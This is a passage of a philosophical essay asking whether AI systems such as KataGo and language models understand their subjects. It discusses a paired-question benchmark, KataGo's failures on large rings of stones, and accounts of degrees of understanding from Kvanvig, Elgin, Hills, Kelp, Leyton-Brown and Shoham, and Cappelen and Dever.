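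Removing the feature that made a question hard can help separate these possibilities. Someone who wants to buy a gift card at the car wash should walk. A model that has only learned to answer "drive" whenever a question mentions a car wash will get the famous question right and this one wrong. Li and colleagues wrote 100 such pairs about everyday decisions. In one version, a hidden requirement rules out the tempting option. In the other, a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes the requirement. Selectivity is the share of times a model answers as if the requirement applies when it does, minus the share of times it answers that way when the requirement doesn't apply.

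| | Heeds it when it applies | Acts on it when it doesn't | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes on the usual kind of question, so by that measure its gap had closed. The other half of the pairs shows that some of its success came from favouring the cautious option, but its selectivity is far from zero, so caution can't explain all of it. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as selective as the people, although the researchers kept only scenarios on which most raters agreed, which inflates the human score.

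One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on the researchers' earlier, unpaired test but did not improve its selectivity on the pairs. Someone who saw only the first result could have concluded that the model had learned to notice hidden requirements.

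## Can understanding be partial?

A natural response to KataGo's lost rings is that it understands Go, but not completely. People often describe each other this way, saying that a student understands evolution a little, fairly well or better than her teacher. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, mostly agree that understanding comes in degrees but disagree about what a person with more understanding has more of. Their accounts have different implications for a player who fails only in one kind of position.

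### More and less understanding

Jonathan Kvanvig holds that understanding a subject means seeing how pieces of information about it explain and support one another. Kelp (2017), in *Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding*, takes this to mean that people understand a subject better when their beliefs about it contain more information and fit together better. Kvanvig requires those beliefs to be mostly true but allows some false ones about peripheral matters.

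The mistaken belief that one particular ring of stones is safe is probably peripheral to understanding Go, since such rings hardly ever occur. But if the belief comes from a wrong way of counting liberties, the mistake is central, because every race to capture depends on the count. So on Kvanvig's account, whether losing a ring is compatible with a good understanding of Go depends on what caused the loss.

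Catherine Elgin allows understanding to have falsehoods at its centre as well. Physicists understand gases partly through the ideal gas law, which describes molecules that take up no space and don't attract each other, though no real gas is like this. A method of counting that works for every group except a ring might be a similar useful simplification. But physicists know roughly when real gases depart from the law, whereas KataGo predicted a near-certain win while it was losing. Elgin also requires understanding to respond to evidence, and a fixed copy of the network can't learn from a defeat.

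Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), gives a list of abilities. If q is the reason why p, someone who understands why p can, in suitable circumstances:

- follow another person's explanation of why p
- explain it in her own words
- conclude that p from the information that q
- draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case
- give q as the explanation when told that p
- give the corresponding explanation in a similar case

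A person can have these abilities to a greater or lesser degree. KataGo cannot give or follow explanations, so it does badly on this list however well it handles rings. If explanations are only evidence of understanding, the ability that matters most here is drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. A ring with six liberties shares most of the features that decide a race with a line with six liberties, so failing on the ring would count somewhat against a player's understanding of why the line won or lost.

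Kelp measures understanding by its distance from an ideal. Someone who knew everything about a subject, and whose beliefs depended on one another as the facts do, would understand it as well as anyone could. Other people understand the subject better the closer they come to this ideal. The connections matter because someone could learn each fact from a different informant without connecting any of the facts.

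Kelp admits that he has no full account of this distance. He says only that one person understands better than another if she knows everything the other knows and more, and sees at least the same connections. This doesn't rank KataGo against a beginner, because neither one's knowledge includes the other's. KataGo judges far more positions correctly, but the beginner is right about some that KataGo gets wrong.

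On Kelp's view, context determines how close to the ideal a person must come before we can say that she "understands". Primary-school teachers discussing an exam can truly say that an eight-year-old understands human evolution, while a committee hiring a biology professor can truly deny it. Similarly, someone who wants help reviewing his games could truly say that KataGo understands Go, while the organiser of a prize match could truly deny it if all the entrants knew the ring attack. This resolves the dispute over whether KataGo understands Go a little too easily, because the people arguing usually think they are contradicting each other, not talking about different tasks.

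*Explicating objectual understanding* requires an agent to be committed to a theory of the subject, then grades her understanding by how well she can use the theory, how well it fits the facts and how justified her commitment is. Grading use and fit separately helps distinguish a player who flawlessly applies a faulty method of counting from one who knows the right method but often slips. The first does better on use and the second on fit, so a single grade could be the same for both.

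### A passing grade and a limit on ridiculous answers

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, offer a definition with numbers in it. They define a subject, or "scope", by a set of questions and the probability that each one comes up. Every answer gets a score from 0 to 1, and an answer that scores 0 is ridiculous. "I don't know" is a poor answer to 1 + 1 but a good one to an unsolved problem in mathematics. A system understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

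average score ≥ PG

probability of a ridiculous answer ≤ RID

PG is the passing grade, for example 0.7. RID is the limit on the rate of ridiculous answers, for example 0.001. One way to choose this limit is to require a 95% chance of answering 100 questions without a ridiculous answer. Then (1 − RID)^100 = 0.95, so RID is about 0.0005. Leyton-Brown and Shoham don't set RID to zero, because we still credit people with understanding after an occasional ridiculous answer, and no finite test could show that a system never gives one.

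Leyton-Brown and Shoham judge understanding strictly by ability. They think looking inside a system adds nothing useful to the evidence from its answers, so Block's table of conversations could meet their standard.

Testing the second condition takes many questions. A system that gives no ridiculous answers to 1,000 random questions could still give them at a rate of almost 0.003. After 10,000 questions without a ridiculous answer, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.0003.

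Explanations can reduce the number of questions a tester needs to ask. If half the questions in a scope are multiplications, and the system gives a correct, exact method for multiplying, the tester only needs to ask about the other half. This assumes that the system always uses the method it gives. A model that defines a rhyme scheme correctly and then breaks it violates that assumption. Leyton-Brown and Shoham describe a similar problem from 2023, when ChatGPT was asked which of two events started first without enough information to tell. It chose one event, switched to the other when questioned, and gave a confident explanation both times.

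### Two players with the same average

Suppose two Go players, Anna and Ben, each choose a good move in 99.9% of the positions they meet. Anna has a 0.1% chance of choosing a bad move in any position. Ben always chooses a bad move in one kind of position, which makes up 0.1% of those he meets, and never does in any other.

Their averages are identical. Their results in actual games may not be. If each makes 100 moves in a game, Anna makes at least one mistake in

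1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

of her games. Ben's bad positions might come in runs of ten, because a ring stays on the board for a while. He would then make mistakes in only 1% of his games and seem the more reliable player, until he met someone who knew his weakness.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Good moves overall | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Good moves in Ben's bad kind of position | 99.9% | 0% |
| Games with a mistake, against ordinary opponents | 9.5% | 1% |
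| Games with a mistake, if the opponent can bring about that kind of position nine times in ten | 9.5% | about 90% |

A separate limit on ridiculous answers doesn't necessarily distinguish the two players. If every mistake scores 0, both average 0.999 and give ridiculous answers at a rate of 0.001. Both would pass a limit of 0.001 and fail a limit of 0.0005.

The limit distinguishes them only if Ben's mistakes are worse. Suppose that a mistake scores 0 if a beginner would have avoided it and 0.5 otherwise. All of Ben's mistakes score 0, but only a tenth of Anna's do. Her rate of ridiculous answers is now 0.0001, so with a limit of 0.0005 she counts as understanding Go and he doesn't. But the limit detects only how bad the mistakes are, not whether they form a pattern, which is what an opponent can exploit.

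An opponent who chooses the positions changes the probabilities in the definition. If a fraction f of the positions are the kind Ben handles badly, his average score is 1 − f and his rate of ridiculous answers is f, while Anna's scores stay the same. Ben exceeds the limit on ridiculous answers once f is above 0.0005, and falls below a passing grade of 0.7 once f is above 0.3.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham allow the probabilities to reflect how common, important or difficult the questions are. They could therefore say that Ben understands Go as people normally play it but not as his enemies play it, even though the rules and the possible positions are the same. That is useful to know about Ben, but it is odd to say that his understanding of Go depends on his opponent.

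A random test could also miss a rare enough weakness entirely. If Ben's bad kind made up one position in a million, a random test of 10,000 positions would have a 99% chance of containing none. Ben would then pass the test and, by the definition, understand Go, even though his enemies could still beat him.

The definition could instead require a passing grade on every *kind* of position. Anna would then pass and Ben would fail, whoever they played. But it is hard to decide what counts as a kind. A program with no randomness makes the same mistake every time a position returns, so even a program with scattered mistakes would score 0 on a "kind" that contained only one of the positions it gets wrong. A kind must therefore be broad enough to describe without listing its members. Ben could correct all his mistakes if he learned what his bad positions had in common, while Anna would have to correct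 hers one position at a time.

### One verdict on the whole game

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that language models such as ChatGPT are complete linguistic and cognitive agents, which understand questions and have beliefs, desires and plans. Their claim doesn't cover Go programs. They consider it a fallacy to infer from poor performance that a capacity is missing. Eight-year-olds contradict themselves, make things up and walk away mid-conversation, but nobody concludes that they have no beliefs or don't understand language.

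Where a system makes mistakes may matter more than how many it makes. Someone who gets 3477 + 2508 wrong may still be able to add, but someone who says that 1 + 1 is 3 probably can't. Cappelen and Dever reply that a case that is normal for us may be abnormal for a model. People see the inside of a hollow mask as a face that bulges outwards, because human vision works on the assumption that most objects bulge. We attribute the error to the unusual object and don't conclude that people can't see. A model's normal conditions may depend on how its developers designed and trained it.

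By that standard, large rings are abnormal for KataGo. But if we excuse every failure outside the training distribution, no failure on an unfamiliar kind of case can count against a system, and understanding was supposed to explain how a system handles new cases. The reply better defends the claim that a system has a mind at all than the claim that it understands a particular subject. Cappelen and Dever don't excuse every failure. They deny that ELIZA, a 1960s program that gave stock replies, has understanding, because its one method is too narrow and inflexible.

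Their better argument for a single verdict is that a weaker description would lose useful predictions. Someone who believes that KataGo understands Go can predict that it will punish a bad opening, rescue most threatened groups and play well in positions that have never occurred before. Saying only that it outputs moves resembling those in its training games is safer but predicts much less. It may be reasonable to accept an occasional exception to such a useful generalisation. Williamson made a similar allowance for experts with one strange opinion about "if".

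But a single verdict hides the difference between Anna and Ben. If we say that both understand Go, we leave out the weakness that Ben's next opponent most wants to know about. If we say that Ben doesn't understand it, we leave out that he will beat almost everyone who hasn't heard about that weakness.

### A verdict for each part

Cappelen and Dever also describe a case in which a narrower claim is better. A gang's safecracker fails to open a safe. If he can open mechanical and digital locks but not biometric ones, the gang can still use him by choosing different banks. If his failures follow no pattern, saying that he can open some locks and not others doesn't help the gang much.

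KataGo's failures with rings follow a pattern. Saying that it understands ordinary fights but not races involving large rings is more accurate than saying that it does or doesn't understand Go, and players can use that description to judge when to distrust the program. Teachers similarly say that a child understands fractions but not decimals. The pattern is often harder to find with language models. For example, saying that a model understands errands, except some that involve a car, would not help much in predicting its next mistake.

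A more serious difficulty is that understanding a subject is supposed to involve grasping how its parts relate to each other, and the parts of a Go game affect one another. When KataGo wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, its estimate of who is winning is also wrong, and it plays elsewhere on the board when it should be saving the ring. Those moves may look sensible in themselves, but they are part of the same failure.

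Saying that a system understands one part of a subject can also give it too much credit. If KataGo is like the pupil who adds without knowing how to carry, it may not fully understand even the ordinary groups it judges correctly. Beckmann and Queloz's three levels are better suited to this case because they divide understanding by what the system has inside rather than by which positions it gets right.

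### Abilities and mechanisms

We could also stop asking whether KataGo understands Go and instead describe what it can do and how. The description would include how often it wins with a given amount of search, which positions it evaluates incorrectly, whether an opponent can create them, and what the network computes when it evaluates a group of stones. Two people who agreed about all of this would predict the same moves in every game. Any remaining disagreement about whether KataGo understands Go may be only about how to use the word "understand".

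*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argues that many of the classic debates can't be settled from a model's general design, and require experiments on how trained models behave and work internally. Lin distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. By this distinction, the lost rings are evidence only about functional understanding.

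Mitchell and Krakauer propose that there are several distinct kinds of understanding. The human kind relies on mental models of cause and effect and needs little data, while large networks may have a kind based on statistical correlations. Mitchell and Krakauer expect statistical models to do best where there is a huge record of past cases and performance matters most, and human understanding to do best where data are scarce but the causes are clear.

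This fits some of the results in Go and chess, where programs found good moves that surprised grandmasters and lost positions that a beginner would have saved. But calling something a different kind of understanding could excuse any failure, unless each kind has its own standard of failure. The rules of Go provide such a standard, so a player that loses a ring of stones it was trying to keep has failed, however alien its thinking. The two kinds also don't correspond neatly to people and machines, since a small network found a compact method for adding on a clock, and familiar patterns sometimes mislead strong chess players.

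A description of abilities and mechanisms might not end the argument. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Someone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience, for example, won't accept a list of abilities as a substitute. Cappelen and Dever add that finding an unimpressive mechanism doesn't rule out a more impressive description. They imagine a mathematician who proves theorems by watching his colleagues' faces as he writes and continuing whenever they look pleased. If he can prove new theorems this way, and use them to prove others, they think he is doing mathematics.

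The bigger problem is that a complete description would be useless. The convolutional layers of KataGo's 40-block network alone contain about 47 million weights, and a Go player would learn nothing from a list of them. Anyone who shortens the list has to decide what matters. If the network does compute a running sum, a player would learn that it makes mistakes from a description that calls the sum a miscount of liberties, but not from one that calls it correct.
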